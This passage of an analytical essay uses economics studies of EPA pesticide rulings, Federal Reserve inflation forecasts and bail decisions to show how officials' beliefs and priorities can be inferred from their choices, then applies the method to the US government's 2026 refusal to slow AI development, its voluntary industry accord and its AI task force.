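The first figure depends heavily on the assumption that 10,000 workers applied each pesticide to each crop. The EPA seldom reported the number, which Cropper and colleagues say might range from a few dozen to a few thousand. With 1,000 workers, the implied value would be about $355 million. The estimate is also statistically imprecise, with a standard error of $19.5 million and a 95% range from about zero to $74 million.

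The gap between the two groups is nearly 600 to one. Officials may have cared more about a small, identifiable group of workers who each faced a larger risk. Or they may not have believed the estimates for consumers. Those estimates usually assumed that farmers used the pesticide on every acre of the crop and left the maximum legal residue on the food, so officials had good reason to think the estimates were too high.

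The second explanation brings back the problem that the written estimates were supposed to solve. What the model measures is

**implied value = value placed on a case × fraction of the stated risk that officials believed**

If officials thought the risk to consumers was a tenth of the stated figure, they valued preventing a consumer's case at $600,000. If they valued the two kinds of case equally and believed the figures for workers, they thought the risk to consumers was only about one six-hundredth of the stated figure. Cropper and colleagues suggest both explanations, and the decisions cannot show how much of the gap each accounts for.

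The method also requires that the EPA weighed risks against benefits. Some researchers had argued that regulators always ban substances above a certain level of risk and never ban those below a second, lower level. If the EPA worked this way, its decisions would show how much it valued avoiding a cancer case only when the risk fell between those levels, because benefits could not change its decisions outside them. Cropper and colleagues tested this theory and found that it did not fit the decisions significantly better than simple weighing did. The EPA had banned the fungicide captan on 44 fruits and vegetables even though the risk was tiny, apparently because the benefits were negligible too.

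Environmental groups had commented on 73% of the uses that the EPA banned and on 33% of those it allowed. Their comments made a ban more likely, and comments from growers made one less likely. Taking the comments into account raised the implied value of a worker's case from $32 million to $39 million, a change well within the margin of error.

It is hard, though, to tell from a single decision whether officials changed their minds or gave in to pressure. The EPA first proposed to ban 116 pesticide uses and ended up banning 96, with larger swings for some pesticides. It dropped all seven proposed bans on lindane, but went from proposing to ban one use of DBCP to banning all 12. In a separate paper, Cropper, Evans and colleagues note that such reversals should come from new information or revised estimates if the process works as intended. But someone who knew only that the EPA had dropped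 its proposed bans could not tell whether officials now thought lindane safer or had given in to its users.

### Inflation forecasts that missed in one direction

An estimate that officials write down in private may still not be what they believe. Staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, forecast inflation before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates. The Fed releases these forecasts only after five years, so the staff have little reason to slant them for the public. According to the Dallas Fed, a large body of research argues that the staff's forecasts contain information that private forecasters lack.

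Capistrán Carmona (2005), in *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts*, compared Federal Reserve staff forecasts with actual inflation and found a persistent error. The staff mostly forecast too little inflation until Paul Volcker became chairman in August 1979, then too much, by about half a percentage point on average, until the data end in 1998. Earlier researchers had found no bias in the forecasts from 1965 to 1991 because the errors before and after Volcker's appointment cancelled out. His journal article of the same title (Capistrán, 2008) reports the same reversal.

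One explanation is that the staff were wrong about the economy and failed to learn from their errors. The other is that they considered one kind of error worse than the other. Suppose they think inflation is equally likely to be 2% or 4%, and that the harm from an error grows with the square of its size. If errors in both directions are equally bad, their best forecast is the average, 3%. If forecasting too low is four times as bad as forecasting too high by the same amount, their best forecast is 3.6%, even though their belief about inflation is the same.

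Capistrán Carmona asked how lopsided the Fed's dislike of errors would have to be to account for the bias. Let φ be the share of the total weight that falls on forecasting too little inflation, so that 0.5 means equal concern and 0.8 means four to one. Define the error as actual inflation minus the forecast. Then

**φ = ½ × (1 − average error ÷ average size of the errors)**

In the example, inflation turns out 1.6 points below the forecast half the time and 0.4 points above it the other half. The average error is −0.6 and the average size of the errors is 1, which gives the expected 0.8.

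The formula always gives a value between 0 and 1, because an average error can never be larger than the average size of the errors. Any biased forecaster can therefore be described as cautious, so the bias alone cannot show that the forecaster held a mistaken belief.

Capistrán Carmona tested whether a single value of φ could fit several pieces of evidence. If the staff were cautious but used their information well, one value should account for the errors in their forecasts from one to four quarters ahead, and neither their past errors nor private economists' forecasts at the time should help explain what remained. If the staff had ignored useful information, the different pieces of evidence would imply different values of φ.

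For the 76 quarters after Volcker's appointment, the estimate of φ was 0.80 (standard error 0.05). The same value fitted forecasts at all four forecast horizons, and the test did not reject the hypothesis that the staff had used their information well. For the earlier period the estimate was 0.25, which means that forecasting too much inflation was about three times as bad for the Fed as forecasting too little. This estimate is much less certain because it rests on only 41 quarters.

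If this account is right, the Fed's forecasts differ systematically from its beliefs. Capistrán Carmona suggests subtracting half a percentage point from inflation forecasts made after 1979, so a forecast of 3% would mean the Fed expected 2.5%.

The evidence that the staff were cautious rather than mistaken is suggestive but not decisive. Under some kinds of caution, the staff should shade their forecasts more when inflation is harder to predict. If the two possible rates in the example were 2.5% and 3.5%, the best forecast would be 3.3% instead of 3.6%. Capistrán Carmona found that the spread of private forecasts, a rough measure of uncertainty, helped predict the staff's errors. But his equation had no constant term, and the spread is always positive, so a steady bias unrelated to uncertainty could have produced a similar result.

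The test can also miss real mistakes. In his simulations of forecasters who misused information, the test failed to detect some of them in samples of 100 observations when the true φ was 0.8. Larger samples removed the problem. He had fewer than 100 quarters to work with, so he tried to compensate by using several kinds of evidence.

He doubts that the error arose simply because the staff were learning about an economy that had changed. During the 1990s, for example, unemployment could fall further than they expected before inflation rose. But people who are learning should correct themselves gradually, whereas this error lasted almost 20 years and switched direction abruptly. However, other researchers found that the staff's errors from the 1970s to 2007 varied with the president's party, even after allowing for economic conditions. A dislike of inflation that began with Volcker would not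 explain that pattern.

Outside evidence about the Fed's values helps. Capistrán Carmona cites a study of its chairmen which found that Volcker and his successor, Greenspan, were convinced that inflation did great harm, while the policies of the late 1960s and 1970s came from a belief that accepting more inflation could permanently lower unemployment. This fits a change in φ in 1979, but it is not purely a change in values, because a view about how inflation affects unemployment is a belief about how the economy works.

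He also treats the Fed as a single actor, although the staff write the forecasts and a committee sets interest rates, so the caution could be the staff's or the committee's.

### How much the test has to assume

The same ambiguity affects forecasts outside central banking. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show that the usual tests of forecasters' rationality give misleading results if forecasters dislike one kind of error even slightly more than the other. Researchers who took biased survey forecasts as evidence of irrationality may only have found this preference.

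These three economists devised the method that Capistrán Carmona used. They first tried it on forecasts of budget deficits in the G7 countries by the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Once they allowed for forecasters disliking one kind of error more than the other, they rarely found grounds to call the forecasts irrational. A forecaster who expects trouble if a deficit turns out larger than predicted has a reason to predict a large one, even if she believes a smaller one is more likely.

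This flexibility may make the test too lenient. When economists let the loss from an error depend on how the economy actually performed as well as on the size of the error, the Fed's forecasts of economic growth looked perfectly rational. That could mean that the staff had such preferences, or that a sufficiently flexible account of preferences will fit almost any set of forecasts. Later work has also found a serious problem with the original method of identifying φ.

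According to Patton and Timmermann, a researcher can test whether forecasts make good use of information without knowing which errors the forecaster most wants to avoid, but only by assuming more about how the thing being forecast behaves. Researchers can check such assumptions about inflation against decades of quarterly data, but they have no such data for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

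### Bail decisions that no set of priorities can justify

Outcomes can sometimes show that a decision-maker's beliefs are wrong without showing exactly what they are. Judges deciding whether to hold defendants before trial, for example, must weigh the harm of jailing someone against the chance that he will miss his court date if released. A judge who releases many people who then miss court may underestimate that risk, or may think jail is worse than a missed hearing.

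Comparing a judge's decisions across different kinds of defendant can separate his beliefs about risk from the stakes he assigns. If his beliefs are accurate and he jails everyone above a single risk cut-off and releases everyone below it, the people he jails must be riskier on average than those he releases, wherever the cut-off lies. If he jails one group who would have missed court 30% of the time and releases another who miss it 50% of the time, no single cut-off applied to accurate beliefs can explain his choices.

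The difficulty is that nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done. If chance decides which judge gets which case, the releases of a lenient judge help to fill the gap. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants from the same group, with these invented results:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 90 | 60 |
| Released and missed court | 9 | 5 |
| Jailed | 10 | 40 |

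The lenient judge released 90 of his 100 defendants, and 9 of them missed court. If he had released the other 10 too, between 9 and 19 of the 100 would have missed it. The strict judge's 100 defendants should be much the same, and 5 of the 60 he released missed court. So between 4 and 14 of the 40 he jailed would have done so, a rate of 10% to 35%. If the strict judge also releases people from another group who miss court half the time, he is misjudging the risks, unless he has different priorities for the two groups.

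In 2024, the economist Ashesh Rambachan published work that used outcome data and the assignment of cases to judges in this way to find bail decisions that no plausible preferences could justify. Separating beliefs from stakes here depends on an assumption about which preferences are plausible. If the strict judge's second group faces only minor charges, he might reasonably care less about whether they miss a hearing. Cut-offs of 30% for the first group and 60% for the second would then explain all his decisions. To rule this out, a researcher has to argue, on grounds other than the data, that the judge should care equally about a missed hearing in both groups.

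### Which of these conditions AI policy meets

All of these studies drew on many similar decisions, and in each one something other than the decisions supplied part of the answer.

| Decisions | Evidence about beliefs or risks | What the researchers had to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway routes | Consequences of the decisions | Officials expected those consequences |
| 242 of the 245 pesticide rulings | The EPA's own risk estimates | Officials believed the estimates |
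| Inflation forecasts over 76 quarters | Private forecasts, later compared with actual inflation | The staff used their information well and had a steady dislike of one kind of error |
| Bail rulings by many judges | Missed court dates, with comparable cases spread across judges | A judge minds a missed hearing equally in the groups compared |

Governments have made few comparable decisions about AI. Even with 242 rulings under one law, the estimated value the EPA placed on avoiding a worker's cancer case, $35 million, had a standard error of more than half that amount. If precision improves with the square root of the number of decisions, as it usually does, a dozen rulings would have given a standard error of about $88 million.

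The recorded estimates of the probability of catastrophe come mostly from researchers and employees of AI companies, not from the governments choosing policy. The EPA's figures were useful because the agency produced them and officials had them when they decided. A government could create similar evidence by having an agency write down the probability of catastrophe, and the expected effect of each measure, before ministers chose. Even if ministers believed the agency, it might have shaded its figures, as the Fed's staff may have done. Such shading would be harder to detect than the Fed's, because the Fed's forecasts could be compared with actual inflation a few months later.

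Comparable evidence about catastrophe will arrive too late to be useful, and the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about the risk. The chance of getting through five years safely would be about 95% if the annual risk were 1%, and about 99.5% if it were 0.1%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would put the chance of the lower one at just over 51% after five safe years.

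Forecasts of smaller AI accidents can be checked. If officials regularly forecast the number of serious cyberattacks by AI systems, for example, a researcher could compare the forecasts with the actual number and estimate whether officials tend to guess too high or too low. This would help in interpreting their estimates of extinction risk only if they err in the same direction there. They may not, because nobody would be left to blame them for an extinction.

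A version of the bail test can be run without outcomes or a recorded probability. Suppose a government accepts a $100 billion measure that would cut the risk of catastrophe by 5% and refuses a $10 billion measure that would cut it by 10%. Dividing each cost by the measure's efficacy, as before, puts p × L above $2 trillion and also at or below $0.1 trillion, so no combination of credence and valuation of the harm fits both decisions. Either the government disagrees with the observer about what the measures would cost or achieve, or it was not weighing costs against benefits.

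## The US federal government's refusal to slow AI in 2026

The US government has made too few decisions about AI for anyone to estimate its priorities the way economists estimated the EPA's. But its officials spoke about AI often in 2026, and they accepted some measures while refusing others. Each statement or decision is evidence about one or more terms in the condition for acting, p × e × L > C.

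### From the May order to the December deadlines

On 21 May, President Trump cancelled an Oval Office signing of an order on vetting advanced AI models. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he told reporters the United States was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". On 2 June, he signed an order without a ceremony. It lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees.

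Warnings about AI increased in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not unreasonable" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Mason reports that Trump responded on 10 September, saying that he had no concerns about extinction and that the United States led China by about a year.

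On 13 September Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger of AI, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). The next day he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" (Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026)). A week later he said that robots would not attack humans any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). At the United Nations on 22 September he promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*).

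On 29 September the administration announced an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised to set up internal controls and teams to monitor their models, work with outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

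On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests (Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*). It has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

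At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News (2026)). On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines for some of the accord's promises. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. A committee of each board "will aim to" meet by the January date to review compliance (CNA (2026)). The accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026)).

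The next day Trump spoke at the groundbreaking for a chip factory in Phoenix. He said that super intelligence "might be too super" sometimes and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", but also that "whoever wins SI wins" (RealClearPolitics' *Trump Warns* (2026)).

### What the denials of danger show

People can have no concerns about an event because they think it very unlikely, wouldn't mind it much, or expect somebody to prevent it. The word "concern" covers both probability and stakes, so even if Trump meant his answer on 10 September, it doesn't show his view of either one separately.

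His later remarks are more clearly about p, since calling something a hoax implies it won't happen. But in the posts Geo News reports, he also claimed that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing bad or potentially bad things, and that the only guardrails needed were the country itself and a strong and smart president. If he believes this, he may think catastrophe unlikely because he expects to prevent it.

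Trump also listed the AI "hoax" alongside the investigation into his campaign's ties with Russia and his impeachment over Ukraine. He uses the word for his opponents' accusations, and it is as much an attack on their motives as an estimate of probability.

Trump had reasons to deny the danger whatever he believed. He had made data centres central to his economic plans, most Americans opposed them, and midterm elections were due in November. How much an observer can infer from his denial therefore depends on how candid the observer thinks he is. Suppose the observer starts out thinking the president equally likely to have a high or a low credence in catastrophe, and that a president with a low credence would call the fears a hoax 80% of the time. If one with a high credence would do so 60% of the time to protect his plans, the post should raise the observer's probability of a low credence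 only from 50% to 57%. If he would do so just 10% of the time, it should rise to 89%.

Trump's occasional admissions of danger are better evidence of his beliefs than his denials. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements", and in Phoenix he spoke of being careful. Both remarks suggest that he gives some kind of harm a probability above zero, but neither mentions extinction, so they don't suggest that he fears it. He also had a political reason to sound careful. In an AP-NORC poll in late September, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too quickly and 67% disapproved of how he was handling it, according to IBTimes UK.

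Officials have treated smaller dangers as real. After Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting of Wall Street chief executives. O'Brien reports that they warned the executives that the model could apparently find security flaws in the world's software. The December meeting also produced something close to a recorded official estimate, a White House statement that, in the government's assessment, recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (CNA). This assessment covers one narrow danger, includes no number, and does not address distant or limited threats.

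Anyone who inferred from the government's refusal to slow AI that it sees no danger would therefore be wrong. On extinction, the record contains only the president's denials, which are consistent with believing the risk is low but would also be useful to someone who believed it was higher.

### What officials say it would cost to slow down

The administration's statements about C have been more consistent than its statements about p. Trump cited the lead over China as his reason for rejecting the May order and was still talking about it in December. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* in October that "the risk of not being first is high" (STL.News). Scott Kupor, who helps lead the task force, summed up the president's view as "we need to win" (Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*).

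The only figure Trump attached to this loss is the one-year lead, and it doesn't obviously support him. A draft that Politico published on 22 May would have given the government 90 days to review a model. A consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* said that Trump had planned to sign that stricter version but held back after industry objected. If a 90-day review set the whole country back by 90 days, it would use up about a quarter of a one-year lead, and a 30-day review about a twelfth. The real loss would probably be smaller, because developers can keep working on their next model during a review.

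A one-year lead could therefore survive one delay of this length, but perhaps not one for every new model. Trump may also think, as "whoever wins SI wins" suggests, that the country in front will take nearly everything, so even a small increase in the chance of coming second matters a great deal.

Trump's other claim about cost is that regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and he asked why they wanted it. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow development, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him, which suggests that they expected their companies to survive a slowdown. But the cost to a company is not the same as the cost to the country. Large developers could even gain from rules that smaller rivals could not afford. Curi reports that some in Trump's circle worry that regulation would reduce competition.

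C also includes the benefits of AI that slowing down would delay. In Phoenix, Trump promised an audience of chip executives and construction workers millions of jobs and "unbelievable medical and scientific breakthroughs", but he didn't estimate how much would be lost by delaying them. Some people assign a low probability to the danger because they think AI will never be very powerful. Trump is less likely to dismiss it for that reason, since he has called AI possibly the biggest thing there has ever been.

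### Whether slowing down would work

In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because if China did not pause too, Americans could end up under the power of Chinese AI. He did not dispute that AI might get out of control. His doubts were about what a pause by one country would achieve, which bears on e, and where it would leave that country, which bears on C.

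In September 2026, Trump made the stronger claim that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". If that were true, the chance of China following an American slowdown would be close to zero. But *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts even Xi's position with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". iDNES.cz also reports that the two presidents later agreed that safety measures were necessary.

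China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had also warned on 13 September that AI endangered his country's security. Chen was worried about foreign powers and singled out the hacking abilities of American models. A government alarmed about a rival's AI may want to develop its own faster, so his warning doesn't show that China would slow down.

Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" in any form is hard to explain by rivalry alone. A government that refuses to slow down only because of its rival should welcome a deal that binds both. He may doubt that anyone could verify such a deal, or he may have meant worldwide bodies rather than a deal between two governments. If he would also refuse a verifiable deal with China, the explanation would have to be that he thinks the harm is unlikely, doesn't consider it very bad, or values what AI could bring the United States even without a race.

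Kupor has a different reason to doubt that legislation would work. He told Curi that rigid laws could become obsolete at once, and that the worst mistake would be to regulate as if knowledge stood still. He and other officials also think that outside audits and direct reporting to company boards have serious consequences under securities law, which could make them about as effective as government oversight. If they are right, a law would add little to the accord. To interpret the refusal to legislate, an observer would have to estimate how much risk a law would remove beyond what the accord already removes.

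Kupor's argument could also support waiting. Earlier calculations implied that a government waiting for evidence would pay for safety tests, require accident reports and prepare to intervene. The administration has done part of this. The Commerce Department manages voluntary reviews that have covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The task force is expected to study how the government learns of AI-related breaches and hacks and how it could respond better under its existing powers.

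But the tests are voluntary, and the government may not get an independent account of the results. Staff at the federal AI safety centre, a division of the Commerce Department that is meant to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)). If the White House has already settled on its policy, staff would have a reason to slant their findings, making them weaker evidence both of the danger and of what officials believe about it.

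### How bad the harm would be

Almost nothing in the record bears on L. No official has said how bad an AI catastrophe would be, how many deaths it might cause, or how much the government would pay to avoid it. An official who calls a catastrophe a hoax has no need to estimate how bad it would be. The closest evidence is about whose losses count. The task force is meant to protect the interests of "all Americans", which is consistent with a government that doesn't count deaths abroad. But the phrase is standard in American politics, and it is little evidence of how the government values preventing extinction, which would kill all Americans too.

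An observer can avoid estimating L by comparing catastrophe with another outcome the government fears. According to Bill O'Reilly, Trump believes that China would use AI as a weapon and dominate the world. Suppose an official thinks Chinese domination would be exactly as bad as an AI catastrophe. If we ignore the other downsides of slowing AI, L cancels, and the official will slow AI only if doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of Chinese domination.

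If the official puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and thinks slowing down would cut it by a fifth, slowing down lowers the chance by 1 percentage point. He will refuse if he thinks it would also make Chinese domination 2 points more likely. If he put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, slowing down would lower it by 10 points, but he would still refuse if he thought it made domination 15 points more likely. O'Reilly's account, if accurate, is therefore compatible with a high or a low credence in catastrophe. O'Reilly acknowledged that he did not fully understand why Trump seemed less worried about the technology's dangers.

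### Refusing a slowdown and accepting cheap controls

The administration has refused to slow AI or to accept binding rules, but it has accepted 30-day voluntary reviews, company audits and internal controls. On the face of it, its p × L is large enough to justify only measures that impose little burden.

The May and June orders come closest to a clean comparison, because they dealt with the same subject within two weeks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a 30-day review costs $5 billion and cuts the risk by 1%, and a 90-day review costs $40 billion and cuts it by 1.5%. By accepting the 30-day review, the government shows that p × L is above $5 billion ÷ 0.01 = $0.5 trillion. The 90-day review would have cost an extra $35 billion and removed an extra 0.5% of the risk, so refusing it shows only that p × L is at most $35 billion ÷ 0.005 = $7 trillion. Dividing the full $40 billion by 0.015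 would put the upper limit at about $2.7 trillion, which is too low because the government's alternative to the 90-day review was the 30-day review, not doing nothing.

| Review | Cost | Benefit if p × L is $4tn | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 30 days | $5bn | $40bn | **$35bn** |
| 90 days | $40bn | $60bn | $20bn |

A government with a p × L of $4 trillion would choose the 30-day review, though the 90-day review would also be better than no review.

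Nobody can replace these invented figures with real ones, because the government has published no estimate of what either review would cost or achieve. O'Brien also notes that when Trump signed the June order, it was unclear how far it differed from the one he had rejected. The White House described the June order as a way to secure critical infrastructure and strengthen its cyber defences. If the White House had cyberattacks in mind, we can use the order to infer limits on p × L only for cyberattacks, not for extinction.

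The September accord is even weaker evidence of the government's beliefs, because the companies bear most of the cost. Suppose the government spends $10 million on supervising the accord and expects it to cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1%. Accepting it then implies that the government puts p × L above $10 billion. If it values the harm at $200 trillion, it could still put the probability of catastrophe as low as 0.005%. The accord may also help the administration politically by reassuring worried voters a few weeks before an election. If that benefit outweighs the spending, the government would sign even if it were certain that no catastrophe would happen.

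Amodei's proposal is closer to the other end of the range. In an essay in November he called for compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and restrictions on models that fail safety requirements (IBTimes UK). The accord also includes audits, so the main difference is that his rules would be legally binding. If the administration rejected them, it might be because it thought compulsion would achieve little (e) or would slow the leading companies down (C). A sceptic about the danger would also reject them.

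### A divided administration

Curi describes Cabinet factions that are "fiercely divided", whereas the analysis above treats the administration as having a single view. Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. The investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, are wary of slowing development and of new regulation. Michael is one of the four leaders of the task force, which reports to both Trump and Wiles.

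Kupor says there is "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win. That may well be true even if officials disagree about how much danger to accept. Bessent could support reviews because he thinks catastrophe is more likely than Michael does. He could also think it equally likely but care more about cyberattacks on banks, because banks are part of his job. Curi reports no probabilities for any of these officials.

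These divisions matter less if the president makes the decisions himself. The May episode suggests that he makes some of them, because he personally refused to sign a text that his staff had prepared. But he signed another 12 days later, after objections from Sacks and others in the industry. No public reports suggest that he had changed his mind about the danger in between. The wording had changed, and perhaps also the balance of pressure on him, so the reversal is better evidence about C and his advisers than about p.

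Congress is part of the federal government too, and some of its members proposed new limits in September. O'Reilly thought Trump was leaving the matter to Congress and said he would be surprised if Trump vetoed a bill to regulate AI. This is only a commentator's expectation, but if it is right, Trump is declining to propose limits that he would accept from somebody else. He might do that to avoid blame for slowing the industry, since the blame would harm him rather than the country.

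### Other governments that have heard the same warnings

Coxon, Hinton and the others warned the whole world, but governments have responded differently. According to Constantin, the European Commission called for global rules in the same week that Trump dismissed the danger. The European Union enforces some duties under its AI law and has postponed others. The United Kingdom funds a public institute that tests advanced models but has no bill to regulate them.

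The EU regulates AI more strictly than the United States but has postponed some of the duties it imposes, while Britain tests models without regulating them. These choices could reflect how worried each government is, but they could equally come from what each would lose by regulating and how much its rules would achieve. The leading American companies dominate the field, so the United States has a lead to lose and the EU has much less of one. European rules reach American models only where companies offer them in Europe, and a British law would reach a smaller market still.

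In the following table, which again uses invented figures, every government puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% and values the harm at $200 trillion.

| Measure | e | C | p × e × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American slowdown | 8% | $2.5tn | $0.8tn | Refuses |
| European rules | 4% | $100bn | $400bn | Accepts |
| British regulation | 0.5% | $60bn | $50bn | Refuses |
| British testing | 0.01% | $0.1bn | $1bn | Accepts |

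Three governments with identical beliefs and values would behave much as these three do. The real governments may disagree, but their policies would not reveal it. They may also have different evidence. American officials have intelligence reports and the results of the Commerce Department's model reviews, so they could have private reasons to be either more or less worried than Europeans are.

### Which explanations fit the record

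Inattention is a poor explanation for the refusal, because Trump has spoken about AI risk many times, cancelled one order and signed another, and created a task force. The government also sees some danger in AI, since senior officials warned banks about it and Trump has conceded that it has "bad elements".

Everything Trump has said about extinction from AI fits with his thinking it unlikely. It also fits with his thinking that slowing down would have large downsides, which is the reason he and his officials have given most consistently, both before and after the midterm elections. That consistency could reflect a settled view or an agreed message. Vance's answer and Trump's claim about Xi are some evidence that they doubt a slowdown would work, but Trump's opposition to international regulation makes it less likely that this doubt is the whole explanation. There is no direct evidence on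 whether they give little weight to the harm itself.

More than one of these explanations could be true. If Trump thinks the probability of extinction is practically zero, that alone explains the refusal, and he has no need to mention China. He keeps mentioning it, which could mean that he gives the danger some weight, or that he is offering a second argument to people who do. An observer could learn which reasons matter by seeing whether the policy changes when one of them disappears, for instance if China accepted limits that American inspectors could verify.

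The task force's report may provide better evidence. It is due around the beginning of February 2027, if the 120 days run from Trump's announcement. If it estimates the probability of catastrophe and the cost and expected effect of each measure, it would be this administration's first record of such estimates. Even so, the president might not accept them, or the task force might have written them to fit a policy he had already chosen.
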